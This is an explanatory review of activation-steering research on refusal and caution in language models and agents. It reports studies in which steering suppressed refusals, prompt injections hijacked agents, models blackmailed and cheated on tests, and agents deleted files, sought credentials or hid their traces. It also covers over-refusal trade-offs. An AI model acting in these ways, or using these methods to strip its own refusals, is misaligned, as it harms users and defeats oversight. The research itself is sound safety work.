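### An edit that nearly vanishes on harmless prompts

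AlphaSteer has no gate. It calculates a different push for each activation:

*h′* = *h* + *a*·Δ*h*

Here Δ is a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Sheng and colleagues want Δ*h* to be close to zero when the prompt is harmless and close to the refusal vector *r* when the prompt is harmful.

The first property comes from the null space of the harmless activations, the set of directions in which none of those activations has any component. Suppose activations have three entries, and the third is zero for every harmless prompt. The third axis is then the null space. If Δ depends only on the third entry, it gives zero for every harmless prompt.

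For the second property, suppose a typical harmful prompt has the activation (2, 1, 4) and the refusal vector *r* is (2, 0, 0). The rule

Δ*h* = (third entry ÷ 4) × (2, 0, 0)

turns the harmful activation into exactly *r*. At a steering strength of 1, it has these effects:

| Prompt | *h* | Push Δ*h* | *h′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| Harmless | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
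| Harmful | (2, 1, 4) | (2, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 4) |
| New and borderline | (2, 2, 1) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2, 1) |

The push lies along the first axis, which harmless activations also use. The constraint allows this because it limits which part of the activation can trigger a push, but not the push's direction. The borderline prompt gets a quarter of the full push, whereas a gate would apply either the full push or none.

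Real harmless activations don't leave any direction completely empty. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the directions along which these activations extend least as empty, so the push on harmless prompts is small rather than zero. They then choose Δ by regression so that it turns harmful activations into *r* as accurately as possible, with a penalty on large values to prevent overfitting. The protection covers only prompts that resemble the harmless sample, so a new kind of harmless prompt would still get a push if its activation extended into the directions treated as empty.

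The table compares AlphaSteer with the constant push and CAST. "Attacks blocked" is 100% minus the attack success rate, averaged over seven published ways of disguising a harmful request. The over-refusal column is calculated from the share of safe XSTest questions that each model answered.

| Model | Method | Attacks blocked | Safe questions refused | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
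| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48% | 8% | 81% |
| | Constant push | 100% | 96% | 65% |
| | CAST | 81% | 10% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 92% | 9% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 21% | 3% | 96% |
| | Constant push | 100% | 28% | 1% |
| | CAST | 67% | 6% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97% | 4% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 25% | 18% | 79% |
| | Constant push | 99% | 94% | 0% |
| | CAST | 73% | 24% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98% | 21% | 79% |

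AlphaSteer blocked almost as many attacks as the constant push and raised over-refusal by at most 3 points. Its replies to general instructions were also close in quality to the unsteered models' replies. A judge preferred AlphaSteer's replies about 48% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

AlphaSteer's weakest result was on Llama, where it blocked only 63% of attacks written in cipher. The constant push blocked all of them, since it doesn't depend on detecting anything. Any selective method has this weakness, because a disguise that makes a harmful prompt's activation look harmless also reduces the push. The seven attacks were general-purpose, so the results don't show how well AlphaSteer would work against prompts designed specifically to evade it. Sheng and colleagues also say its effectiveness on larger models and reasoning models remains unknown.

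### Many directions with similar effects

AlphaSteer and CAST both push along one refusal vector per layer. Researchers have since found that this vector is one of many that work.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, researchers from the Technical University of Munich and Google defined a refusal direction by its effects. Adding more of it should steadily raise refusal, and removing it should suppress refusal while leaving harmless replies unchanged. They found directions with these properties using gradient descent, which adjusts a vector in small steps to improve a score. On XSTest, models steered with these vectors refused more harmful requests than models steered with difference-in-means vectors at any given level of over-refusal. A better direction can improve this trade-off by changing the order in which the model starts refusing prompts as steering gets stronger.

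The same search also found concept cones of refusal directions. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions, as long as no weight is negative. For example, if *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the basic directions, then 0.6*b*₁ + 0.8*b*₂ also controls refusal. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest weighted sums became less effective as the cones gained dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones.

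Directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers, so the researchers also looked for directions where ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several that influenced refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these together had a greater effect than ablating one, which suggests that they belong to partly separate mechanisms.

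Joad and colleagues' 11 directions typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another and raise refusal by similar amounts, but the model gives different reasons for refusing depending on which direction is used. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied that it didn't understand. Steered along a safety direction, it replied that stealing is illegal and immoral. In all the refusals sampled for the "unsupported requests" direction in Gemma 2 9B, the model cited its own limits. An operator who picks the wrong direction could therefore make a model refuse harmful requests but give users a misleading explanation.

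The internal features behind the 11 directions overlap heavily. Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to list the 1,000 features most associated with each type of refusal, and nearly 900 appeared on all 11 lists. They made most of the lists using the same harmless prompts for comparison, which probably inflates the overlap.

### How many directions an operator needs

An operator may not need to use every refusal direction. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number that gives reliable control. They call a behaviour "*t*-dim steerable" if control improves as the number of directions rises to *t* and then levels off. They tried one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent.

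For refusals that come from safety training, a single direction was enough to cause refusal when added and suppress it when removed. Further directions made little difference. Different ways of building the direction often worked about equally well, which fits the evidence that refusal directions form cones.

Refusal for other reasons was much harder to control, as when a model declines to explain nuclear fission because it was instructed to refuse everything. Wang and colleagues built directions for this kind of refusal by contrasting refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless question. Llama kept refusing even with five directions removed. Qwen's refusals changed, but its text became less coherent. The safety direction did little to suppress these refusals either.

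The two kinds of direction came from different contrasts, one between prompts and the other between replies, so part of the difference may come from the method. The tests also used only 50 prompts in each setting. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a vector built from harmful requests can control all refusals. A medicines tool turns away questions about tax law because of its instructions, and a safety vector may have little effect on those refusals.

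### How the push spreads through the model

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced which parts of a model carry the effect of a refusal vector. They treated each model as a network of connections between its attention parts, MLPs and output. They kept the steered signals on a few connections and reset the others to their unsteered values. In three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, about 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect.

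Overlap in the connections that steering vectors rely on helps explain why different vectors behave alike. Cheng and colleagues compared a difference-in-means vector with two trained vectors in two of the models. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections they relied on overlapped by about 90%. The connections found for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of another. Setting 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero, depending on the model, preserved most of its steering effect.

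Attention does two jobs. It scores how relevant each earlier token is, and it copies information from the tokens that score highly. Cheng and colleagues froze each job in turn at its unsteered values:

| What they froze or removed | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Relevance scores | 9% |
| Copied information | 64% |
| The vector's direct input to the MLPs | 45% |

The refusal vector therefore works mainly by changing the information that attention copies, and it has little effect on which words attention copies from. The vector's direct contribution to that information is the same for every prompt, apart from its scale, so much the same refusal signal enters the model whether the user asks about yoga or bombs. This is consistent with the finding that adding the same vector to every prompt doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones well. Cheng and colleagues studied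 only refusal and steered each model at a single layer, so other kinds of caution may spread through a model differently.

### Models that reason in writing

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and this text becomes part of the input for the answer. Steering can therefore act on the answer directly or change the reasoning that leads to it.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two effects in a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests, all of which the unsteered model refused, and steered it away from refusal with a difference-in-means vector. They varied whether the model kept its original reasoning, wrote new reasoning or had none:

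| Reasoning | Steering during the answer | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 0% |
| Original | On | 39% to 43% |
| None | On | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | On | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | Off | 48% |

Steering reversed fewer than half of the refusals when the model kept its original reasoning. That reasoning, written without steering, often included ethical objections, which stayed in the model's context as it answered. When the model could write new reasoning under steering, both the reasoning and the steering pushed it toward complying.

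The 70% figure is harder to interpret because a model trained to reason may refuse less when it can't reason, even without steering, and Yang and colleagues don't report an unsteered run without reasoning. They conclude that the original reasoning counteracts steering, since removing it made steering more effective. The 48% figure is clearer evidence that the written reasoning affects refusal, because the reasoning given to the model was the only change from the unsteered run.

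Operators should keep steering active while the model reasons, because steering only the final answer may lose more than half of the effect. Switching steering off may not fully restore the model's normal behaviour if reasoning written under steering stays in the conversation. When an operator changes the strength or switches steering off, it would be safer to discard the old reasoning and have the model start again.

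The choice of judge also matters more for these models. Yang and colleagues checked two ways of scoring replies against human labels on 50 examples. Searching for stock phrases found only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier found 84%. An operator who counts phrases could wrongly conclude that steering had removed refusals that were only worded differently.

These results come from one small model and concern steering away from refusal. An operator who wants more caution needs to steer toward refusal, and reasoning that favors answering might weaken that steering in the same way. AlphaSteer's results may not carry over. A CAST gate that checks only the prompt would miss harmful plans that first appear in the reasoning.

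### Whether refusal works like a dial or a switch

A model usually either refuses a request or answers it, so steering acts much like a switch on any single request. Across many requests, the share refused can change gradually because the model switches between answering and refusing at different steering strengths for different requests, as it did in Joad and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B.

The useful range of steering strengths is narrow and differs between models. In Llama 3 8B, strengths up to 1 raised refusal of harmful requests by at most 16 percentage points, but at 2.5 most directions made the model refuse nearly everything. Only this broad pattern is reliable, because the accuracy figures in the Llama results don't match the refusal rates beside them. An operator who tested strengths of 1 and 2.5 and assumed a straight line between them could badly misjudge the effect of strengths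 in between.

Smoothly adjusting how often a model refuses is different from adjusting how harmful a request must be before the model refuses it. CAST's threshold comes closer to controlling the required level of harm, because tightening or loosening it changes which prompts trigger steering. Lee and colleagues illustrate this in one model but didn't study it further. AlphaSteer offers the best evidence so far for gradual control. As its strength increased, it blocked more attacks while performance on harmless tasks stayed about the same.

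Selectively reducing refusal has been tested less. Lee and colleagues subtracted the refusal vector only when a prompt matched a chosen category, which reduced refusal in that category. When they combined this with a rule that added refusal elsewhere, the two rules sometimes conflicted, which could weaken the added refusals. A category such as health advice contains both harmless and harmful requests, so lowering refusal for the whole category could let some harmful ones through. Avoiding this would require a condition that separates harmful from harmless requests within the category, which is much harder than telling health questions from recipes.

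## Steering caution in agents that take actions

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It acts through a tool, such as by running a command or sending an email, then reads the result and chooses its next action. A chat model that refuses a request usually does so in its first few words, but an agent can go wrong many steps into a task that nobody would refuse. An agent asked to fix a bug might read the code, run the tests, edit two files and then overwrite a colleague's work to get its own change in. For an agent, caution means checking, asking the user or stopping before an action that can't be undone.

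The timing of steering matters. Steering towards refusal from the first step could make the agent abandon an ordinary task, but steering after the agent has deleted a file is too late to prevent the deletion. Danger may also arise from a combination of steps. Creating an empty script and changing its permissions are harmless, but a later step can fill the script with destructive commands. The operator needs a monitor that checks each step and triggers steering when needed.

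### Steering compared with a written reminder

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor, called DART, in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*. Whenever a user message or tool result enters the agent's context, DART measures how far the activation at the last token has moved along a direction that separates harmful runs from harmless ones. It adds up these movements and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which is set so that about 10% of harmless runs exceed it.

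Adding up the movements lets several small steps trigger an alarm together, but small errors also add up. In one measurement on Qwen3-8B, an ordinary step lowered the total by about 6. After five such steps, an attack that raised the total by 20 would still leave it about 10 below its starting point. Wang and colleagues removed the parts of the direction along which ordinary steps move most. This raised the share of attacks caught in otherwise harmless runs from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model.

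After an alarm, DART adds a reminder to the context instead of steering the model. The reminder quotes the passage responsible for the largest movement, with an instruction not to act on it. To test whether steering would work better, Wang and colleagues collected runs in which an agent had obeyed a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in material the agent reads. They went back to the point just before the harmful action, intervened and let the model continue. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent dropped the attacker's action and still pursued the user's task.

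The steering edit pulls the activation back towards its usual position:

*h′* = *h* − *a*·(*h*·*u* − *m*)*u*

Here *u* is a direction built the same way as the monitor's, and *m* is the average projection on *u* in clean runs. Suppose *m* is 2 and the planted instruction has raised the projection to 12. A strength of 0.5 lowers the projection to 7, a strength of 1 restores it to 2, and a strength of 2 lowers it to −8, which is as far below the clean average as 12 is above it.

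| Intervention on Qwen3-14B | Successful cases |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Steering at a strength of 1 or less | At most 16% |
| Steering at a strength of 2, average over three middle layers | 43% |
| Steering at a strength of 2, best layer (halfway through the model) | 68% |
| Steering at a strength of 2, average over earlier and later layers | 5% |
| One-line reminder | 52% |

At its best setting, steering beat the reminder by only about six of 37 test cases. That setting pushed the projection past its clean average. Restoring the projection only to that average rarely worked, which suggests that this direction carries only part of the planted instruction's influence. The instruction also remains in the context, where later layers can still attend to it.

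Steering layers near the end of the model succeeded only 2% to 4% of the time, even though it moved the projection furthest there. The gap between clean and attacked runs was also widest in late layers, so a builder who chose a layer by that gap would pick one where steering rarely works. Wang and colleagues think the action is already determined by then, so the edit only garbles the wording.

They prefer the reminder even though steering can be stronger. Steering requires a search for the right layer and strength, and the method offers no way to calibrate either for a new model. An edit to the activations also doesn't take into account which passage caused the alarm, and it doesn't appear in the transcript. With a reminder, anyone who reviews the run can see what the monitor flagged and what the agent read next.

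With the reminder, DART reduced the attack success rate from 84% to 25%, averaged over six models, on a benchmark that splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. On the benchmark that hides attacks in harmless runs, the rate fell from 97% to 52%. These rates count an attack as successful unless the agent's final reply is a refusal, so they don't measure how much harm the agent did along the way. The monitor caught every attack on the first benchmark, so the remaining 25% succeeded despite the reminder.

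The reminder can also backfire, because it quotes the attacker's instruction and small models sometimes follow the quotation. In one test of data theft, it raised attack success from 33% to 87% in Qwen3-8B and from 7% to 38% in Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing the suspicious passage with a note that it had been withheld kept attack success at 9% or below in every model tested this way, but agents usually completed fewer of their tasks. Operators can check whether the reminder backfires on their model by trying it on known attacks before deployment.

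Neither intervention makes an agent careful in general. The direction mainly detects planted instructions, whether or not they are harmful. It flagged harmless ones 98% of the time, almost as often as malicious ones. It was much worse at detecting unsafe actions that the agent chose when no attacker was involved. In the more capable models, it scored at most 0.65 to 0.71 on these, where 0.5 is chance.

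### Choosing a strength at each step

In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for a new steering strength whenever the monitor found a harmful step, instead of using a fixed one. Their agents were built on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and typed commands into a Linux computer. The agents attempted 194 tasks, about half of them malicious, inside sealed test environments.

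People and language models labelled each step by what the agent was doing, not by the purpose of the task. Reading a file during an attack counted as harmless, while installing a backdoor counted as harmful. The researchers included harmless steps that resembled attacks so that the monitor couldn't rely on how a command looked. The monitor is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the entries of one activation. It classified 95% to 99% of steps correctly on new tasks.

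The probe also flagged 42 of 44 steps that came just before a harmful one, which would give an operator time to intervene. But this test contained no harmless steps, so it doesn't measure how often the probe would raise a false early alarm.

Luo and colleagues steer by adding the same number, the steering strength, to the ten activation entries that matter most to the probe, at every token. A second, larger model chooses the strength. It tries a value, scores the resulting action for safety and usefulness, and tries again, about eight times per flagged step. Safety counts for 60% of the score. The average chosen strength was 1.6 for Llama, 7.9 for Qwen and 59 for Gemma.

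| Model | Harmful actions, no defence | With a written reminder | With standard steering | With Agent MechSuits | Collapsed replies, before and after Agent MechSuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 48% | 43% | 17% | 2% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 83% | 74% | 4% | 4% → 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 64% | 71% | 14% | 0% → 14% |

On average across the three models, the rate of harmful actions fell from 86% to 12%, while the rate of collapsed replies, which repeat a phrase three or more times or break off in mid-sentence, rose from 2% to 19%. Assuming no reply was both harmful and collapsed, only about 55% of the steered Llama replies were safe and coherent. The test was also small, as the percentages imply 23 steps for Qwen and 14 for Gemma. The protected agents still completed 91% to 96% of the harmless tasks they had completed without protection.

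Much of the benefit may come from the search rather than the direction. When Luo and colleagues replaced the ten chosen entries with ten random ones and kept the search, harmful actions still fell to 26% in both Llama and Qwen. Any push varies the agent's next action somewhat, and a capable judge that reads eight versions can often find a safe one. The chosen entries did better than random ones, especially in Qwen, but in Llama the method was sensitive to the number of entries steered. Harmful actions remained at 64% with five entries and 60% with fifteen.

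The judge already scores the safety of every proposed action at a flagged step, so an operator could have it block the dangerous ones instead of steering the agent. Steering can still help by making the agent explain its refusal or return to the task.

In a separate test with planted instructions, the probe didn't reliably detect the attack. When the researchers applied the steering vector by hand at the right step, attack success in Qwen fell from 87% to 7%, and no replies collapsed. A steering vector can therefore work even when the probe fails to trigger it.

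Agent MechSuits' large lead over a written reminder doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result. Their reminder named the suspicious passage, while the one in this comparison was a general-purpose defence for chatbots. Agent MechSuits also had about eight attempts at each step, compared with one for the reminder.

### Judging an action unsafe and taking it anyway

An agent can recognise that an action is forbidden and still prefer it. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote workplace scenarios in which a policy prohibited an action the agent could take, such as sharing data with someone not authorised to receive it. Each model saw two versions of every scenario, one asking for a verdict of ALLOW or BLOCK and the other asking the model to choose its next action from a list.

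Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it in 16 of 60 test scenarios. Mistral Small did so in 35, and Gemma 3 27B in all 60.

The models still encoded which actions the policy forbade when they turned from judging to acting, but this information had little influence on their choices. To test whether it was still present, the researchers trained a probe to detect forbidden actions from activations recorded while the models were judging, then applied it unchanged to activations recorded while they were choosing. The probe scored between 0.76 and 0.88, well above chance.

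They then built two steering vectors for each model. The judgement vector points in the direction that most quickly shifts the verdict from ALLOW to BLOCK, and the action vector in the direction that most quickly lowers the model's preference for the forbidden action over the alternatives. When the two vectors had the same length, the judgement vector reliably shifted the verdict, but its effect on the choice of action was 1% to 4% of the action vector's.

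The same thing happened when a model gave its verdict and chose its action in a single conversation. Chen and colleagues fixed the written verdict as BLOCK and steered the activation just before it. The judgement vector pushed the model strongly towards that verdict but changed the later choice of action no more reliably than a random vector did.

An operator who wants a more careful agent should therefore build the steering vector from what the agent does rather than from how it assesses actions. Kocielnik and colleagues' tests on gambling games also suggested this. The operator should also test the steered agent's behavior, because it may call more actions unsafe and still take them.

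Text had more influence than the judgement vector. When Chen and colleagues inserted a BLOCK verdict into the prompt themselves, all three models' preferences shifted strongly. They suggest that a written verdict acts as new information when the model chooses its action, whereas the internal state that produced the verdict isn't passed on. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues' reminder worked as well as it did.

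The study measured the probability models assigned to each action on a list, but the models didn't carry out any of the actions. Even the action vector had small effects on this measure. In Qwen, it changed the forbidden action's average log-probability, relative to the alternatives, by about 0.1 per token. The experiment shows which vector has more influence, but not how often either would stop an agent.

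### Emotion vectors in Claude

The studies so far have used small or medium-sized open models. In experiments, Anthropic has steered its own much larger models using vectors for emotions.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions, which gives a difference in means that contrasts each emotion with the others. They also removed the directions along which activations on neutral text vary most.

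*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) cites results from steering with these vectors in a simulated company where the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone. Strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero. Steering towards desperation also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%.

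The effects of steering weren't always visible in the model's text. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, notes that under the desperation vector the model cheated in calm, orderly prose. When the researchers subtracted the calm vector instead, it also cheated more, but with outbursts in capital letters and open statements that it was going to cheat. Someone who checked only the tone of the replies would have noticed only the second case.

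Experiments on a later model point the opposite way from these results, which suggest that an operator who wants a careful agent should make it calm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners, describes tests on an earlier version that was more prone to reckless actions. The researchers took records of real programming sessions inside the company in which the agent had done something destructive without permission. It had, for example, deleted files the user hadn't asked it to delete, overwritten another developer's work, and changed a live database when the user had only asked a question about it. The researchers cut each record just before the destructive action, steered the model and let it continue.

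| Vectors added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personality traits, such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" | More | Fewer |

Anthropic shows the sizes of these effects only in a chart, which plots the difference between adding each kind of vector and subtracting it. The direction of the effects is clear, but the chart doesn't show how far adding a vector moves the model from its normal behaviour. The same pattern appeared in sessions without steering, where positive emotion vectors were more active just before a destructive action than before a pause to think.

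The result is counter-intuitive because people associate calm with good judgement and frustration with rash decisions. Anthropic explains it by how much the model thinks before acting. In these sessions, the agent was less likely to do damage if it first wrote out its reasoning, apparently because this drew attention to the risks. Positive emotion vectors seem to make the model act without pausing, while negative ones seem to make it stop and think, much as people in a low mood tend to ruminate.

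This may also reconcile the two sets of experiments. Overwriting a colleague's work is often thoughtless, so more deliberation helps prevent it, but a model under pressure could use the extra deliberation to plan blackmail. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has published a test of both kinds of misbehaviour in one model with the same vectors. Until someone does, an operator who steers an agent toward calm to discourage cheating can't assume that it will also be careful with files.

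Emotion vectors also change a model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities and steered it while it read some of them. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's preference score by an average of 212 points. On the usual scale for such scores, that would raise the chance of the model choosing the activity from 50% to about 77%. Steering with the "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303 points.

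Anthropic steered a sparse autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code in several settings. In one session, a user had asked the agent to submit a change that needed credentials it didn't have, and the agent searched the computer's memory for them. Weakening the feature stopped the search, because the agent no longer considered it and worked by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also stopped the search, because the agent called the task unsafe and declined. In some other settings, a moderate push increased the bad behaviour and a stronger push suppressed it, so an operator who tested only one strength could conclude that the feature made the agent reckless or that it did the opposite, depending on the strength chosen.

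### What the emotion vectors represent

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people influenced by an emotion. They don't claim that the model feels anything. They also found no lasting emotional state in the activations. The vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, including the user's or a story character's.

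Goldenberg and Gross, both psychologists, think that even the term "functional" is too strong. In their account, an emotion interprets a situation and then reorganises how a person responds to it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They see some evidence of interpretation in Claude but none of reorganisation, and conclude that the vectors probably represent concepts of emotions. They also point out that brain studies haven't found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion, so a single fixed vector for fear looks more like the meaning of a word than a state of mind.

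The second argument is weaker than it looks because averaging over 1,200 stories produces one vector per emotion however much the stories differ. The vector's existence therefore doesn't show that the model represents fear in the same way each time. The Mythos Preview experiments also bear on the first argument, because a vector that makes an agent deliberate less before acting changes how the agent decides. That is closer to reorganisation than a change of tone would be. Goldenberg and Gross discuss only the Sonnet results, and they would probably want to see lasting effects on several processes at once.

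Peiris suggests instead that the vectors track the kind of situation the model is in. People use emotional language to describe situations, so a vector built from stories about desperation will also pick up having few options left. This would explain why paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a personality trait, have the same effect on destructive actions, since both belong to situations that call for care. It also fits a case in which the model tried to prove an unprovable statement. The desperation vector became less active once the model settled on a trick that gave it a way to finish, and the vectors for hope and satisfaction became more active as it presented a false proof.

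Peiris also argues that if desperation were driving the cheating, the steered model should have sounded desperate. This is less convincing, since an internal state can affect a choice without affecting the wording. Anthropic may already have data that could partly settle the disagreement. In two sessions, the model hid what it had done, once by writing code that erased its own traces. Anthropic analysed these sessions with sparse autoencoder features but didn't report the emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were active, an operator who watched only for desperation would miss some of the most worrying behaviour.

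The measured effects of steering still hold, but they may not recur in every task. If the vectors represent situations rather than moods, a "calm" vector may work in tasks that resemble the original stories and fail where mood and circumstances are linked differently.

### Negative emotions and the model's welfare

Taken at face value, the Mythos Preview results are a reason to make a programming agent slightly frustrated or paranoid. But this could be bad for the model, because an operator would keep it in something like distress through every session, perhaps in thousands of copies, to prevent the loss of some files. Anthropic writes in the system card that it remains "deeply uncertain" whether Claude has experiences or interests that matter morally.

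The dispute over what the vectors represent doesn't settle whether steering harms the model. If they represent only concepts or situations, adding one may be no worse than giving the model a tense story to read. But Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether the model has experiences, and Goldenberg and Gross set conscious feeling aside. An operator has to weigh a possible harm to the model against a benefit that Anthropic hasn't quantified.

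Steering with an emotion vector also has a practical drawback. It makes the model's writing match the emotion, so a more careful assistant might also sound suspicious or irritable to users.

The operator may be able to avoid this trade-off. The vectors for "cautious", "analytical" and "perfectionist" also made the agent think more and take fewer destructive actions, and they don't depend on a negative emotion. They are better to try first, provided the operator tests them on the actions the agent will take.

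## Testing whether the direction is what the model uses

The experiments so far show that pushing activations along a direction can make a model more or less cautious, but not that an unsteered model uses that direction when deciding whether to answer, gamble or stop.

A direction can track the right concept and work for steering even if the model doesn't normally use it. Suppose a model abstains on questions about unfamiliar names because of signal A. Signal B also rises on unfamiliar names, but on ordinary text it stays between 0 and 30, and later parts of the model respond to it only above 60. If someone looking for a caution direction finds B and pushes it to 120, the model abstains, but through a pathway that ordinary text never activates.

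An operator may not notice the difference until something changes. Ablating B would not fix over-abstention, because A causes the model to abstain. Updating the model could also stop the steering from working, since training on ordinary text does nothing to preserve the response to very large values of B.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call a working steering vector a "control handle". They argue that claiming the model has a variable for refusal requires more evidence, because the vector may mix several concepts, be one of many that work, or exploit a shortcut. They reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supports.

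### A feature for unfamiliar names

The most thorough test of this problem used a sparse autoencoder feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for features that were active at the last token of unknown names but not of known ones. The best feature distinguished the two across all four types and was active on "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist.

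With this feature's direction added, the chat version of the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. Editing the weights so that no part of the model could write along the direction greatly reduced such refusals, which suggests that the model uses the direction.

But the steering strength was very large, between 400 and 550, or about twice the length of a typical activation at that layer. By comparison, the confidence vector that changed abstention in Gemma 3 was only 6% as long as a typical activation. The effect was also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports a feature in the larger Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown names fairly well, but steering with it did not help the model decline the right questions.

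### Four claims about a feature

In October 2026 Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, audited the Gemma feature. They distinguish four claims, each of which needs its own test:

| Claim | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature tracks the concept | Check that it separates known from unknown names on new data |
| Control | Changing the feature changes behaviour | Steer, and compare the value reached with the natural range |
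| Sufficiency | The feature's natural values are enough to produce the behaviour | Installation |
| Use | The model's own behaviour depends on the feature | Removal and downstream rescue |

Successful steering is only weak evidence that the model itself uses a direction, because most candidate directions may be able to steer it. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 88 of 100 refusal-related features at one layer of Gemma 2 2B could steer the model at some strength between 2 and 10.

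The tests for sufficiency and use only set a feature to values that it takes on real prompts. They work on pairs of questions, one about a known name (*c*₀) and one about an unknown name (*c*₁). The feature's natural values on the two are *z*₀ and *z*₁, and *Y*(*c*, *z*) is the abstention rate on question *c* with the feature set to *z*. The natural contrast is the ordinary difference in abstention between the two kinds of question:

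*D* = *Y*(*c*₁, *z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₀, *z*₀)

**Installation** copies the unknown name's value into the known-name question and measures how much of the contrast appears:

installation = [*Y*(*c*₀, *z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₀, *z*₀)] / *D*

**Removal** copies the known name's value into the unknown-name question and measures how much of the contrast disappears:

removal = [*Y*(*c*₁, *z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₁, *z*₀)] / *D*

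**Downstream rescue** starts with an edit at an earlier layer that lowers abstention on the unknown-name question. It then restores the feature's natural value at its own layer, with the first edit still in place, and measures how much of the lost abstention returns:

rescue = (rate after restoring − rate after the first edit) / (original rate − rate after the first edit)

Che and Li measure how sufficient a feature is by the installation effect, and how much the model uses it by the larger of the removal and rescue effects. They take the larger because either test can miss a feature that matters. If several parts of the model carry the same information, removing one changes little, but restoring one can bring the behaviour back. If several parts have to work together, restoring one isn't enough, but removing one disrupts the behaviour.

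On Llama 3.1 8B, they tested a difference in means between unknown and known names instead of a single feature, using 400 pairs of questions.

| Questions | Edit | Abstentions out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Known names | None | 120 |
| Known names | Unknown name's value installed | 280 |
| Unknown names | None | 299 |
| Unknown names | Known name's value copied in | 287 |
| Unknown names | Earlier layer edited | 249 |
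| Unknown names | Earlier layer edited, direction restored | 262 |

The natural contrast is 299 − 120 = 179 questions. Installation is (280 − 120) / 179 = 0.89, removal is (299 − 287) / 179 = 0.07, and rescue is (262 − 249) / (299 − 249) = 0.26.

### Inside and outside the natural range

Che and Li first repeated the published steering on Gemma 2 2B, at a strength of 400. On 400 questions about unknown names, abstention rose from 33% to 79%. The phrase-matching rule used in the original experiment would have counted 92% of the same steered replies as abstentions, so part of the near-total effect originally reported probably came from the scoring.

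They then set the feature to chosen values on 400 new questions. Without steering, the feature's median value was about 5 and it never rose above 31.7, but the published steering raises it to about 118.

| Value of the feature | Abstention | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% | |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of natural values | 38.5% | +1.5 points |
| 117.8, the value that published steering reaches | 49.0% | +12.0 points |

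The 95% interval for the effect of the natural value runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points, so that value may have had no effect. Only the value far outside the natural range clearly changed behaviour.

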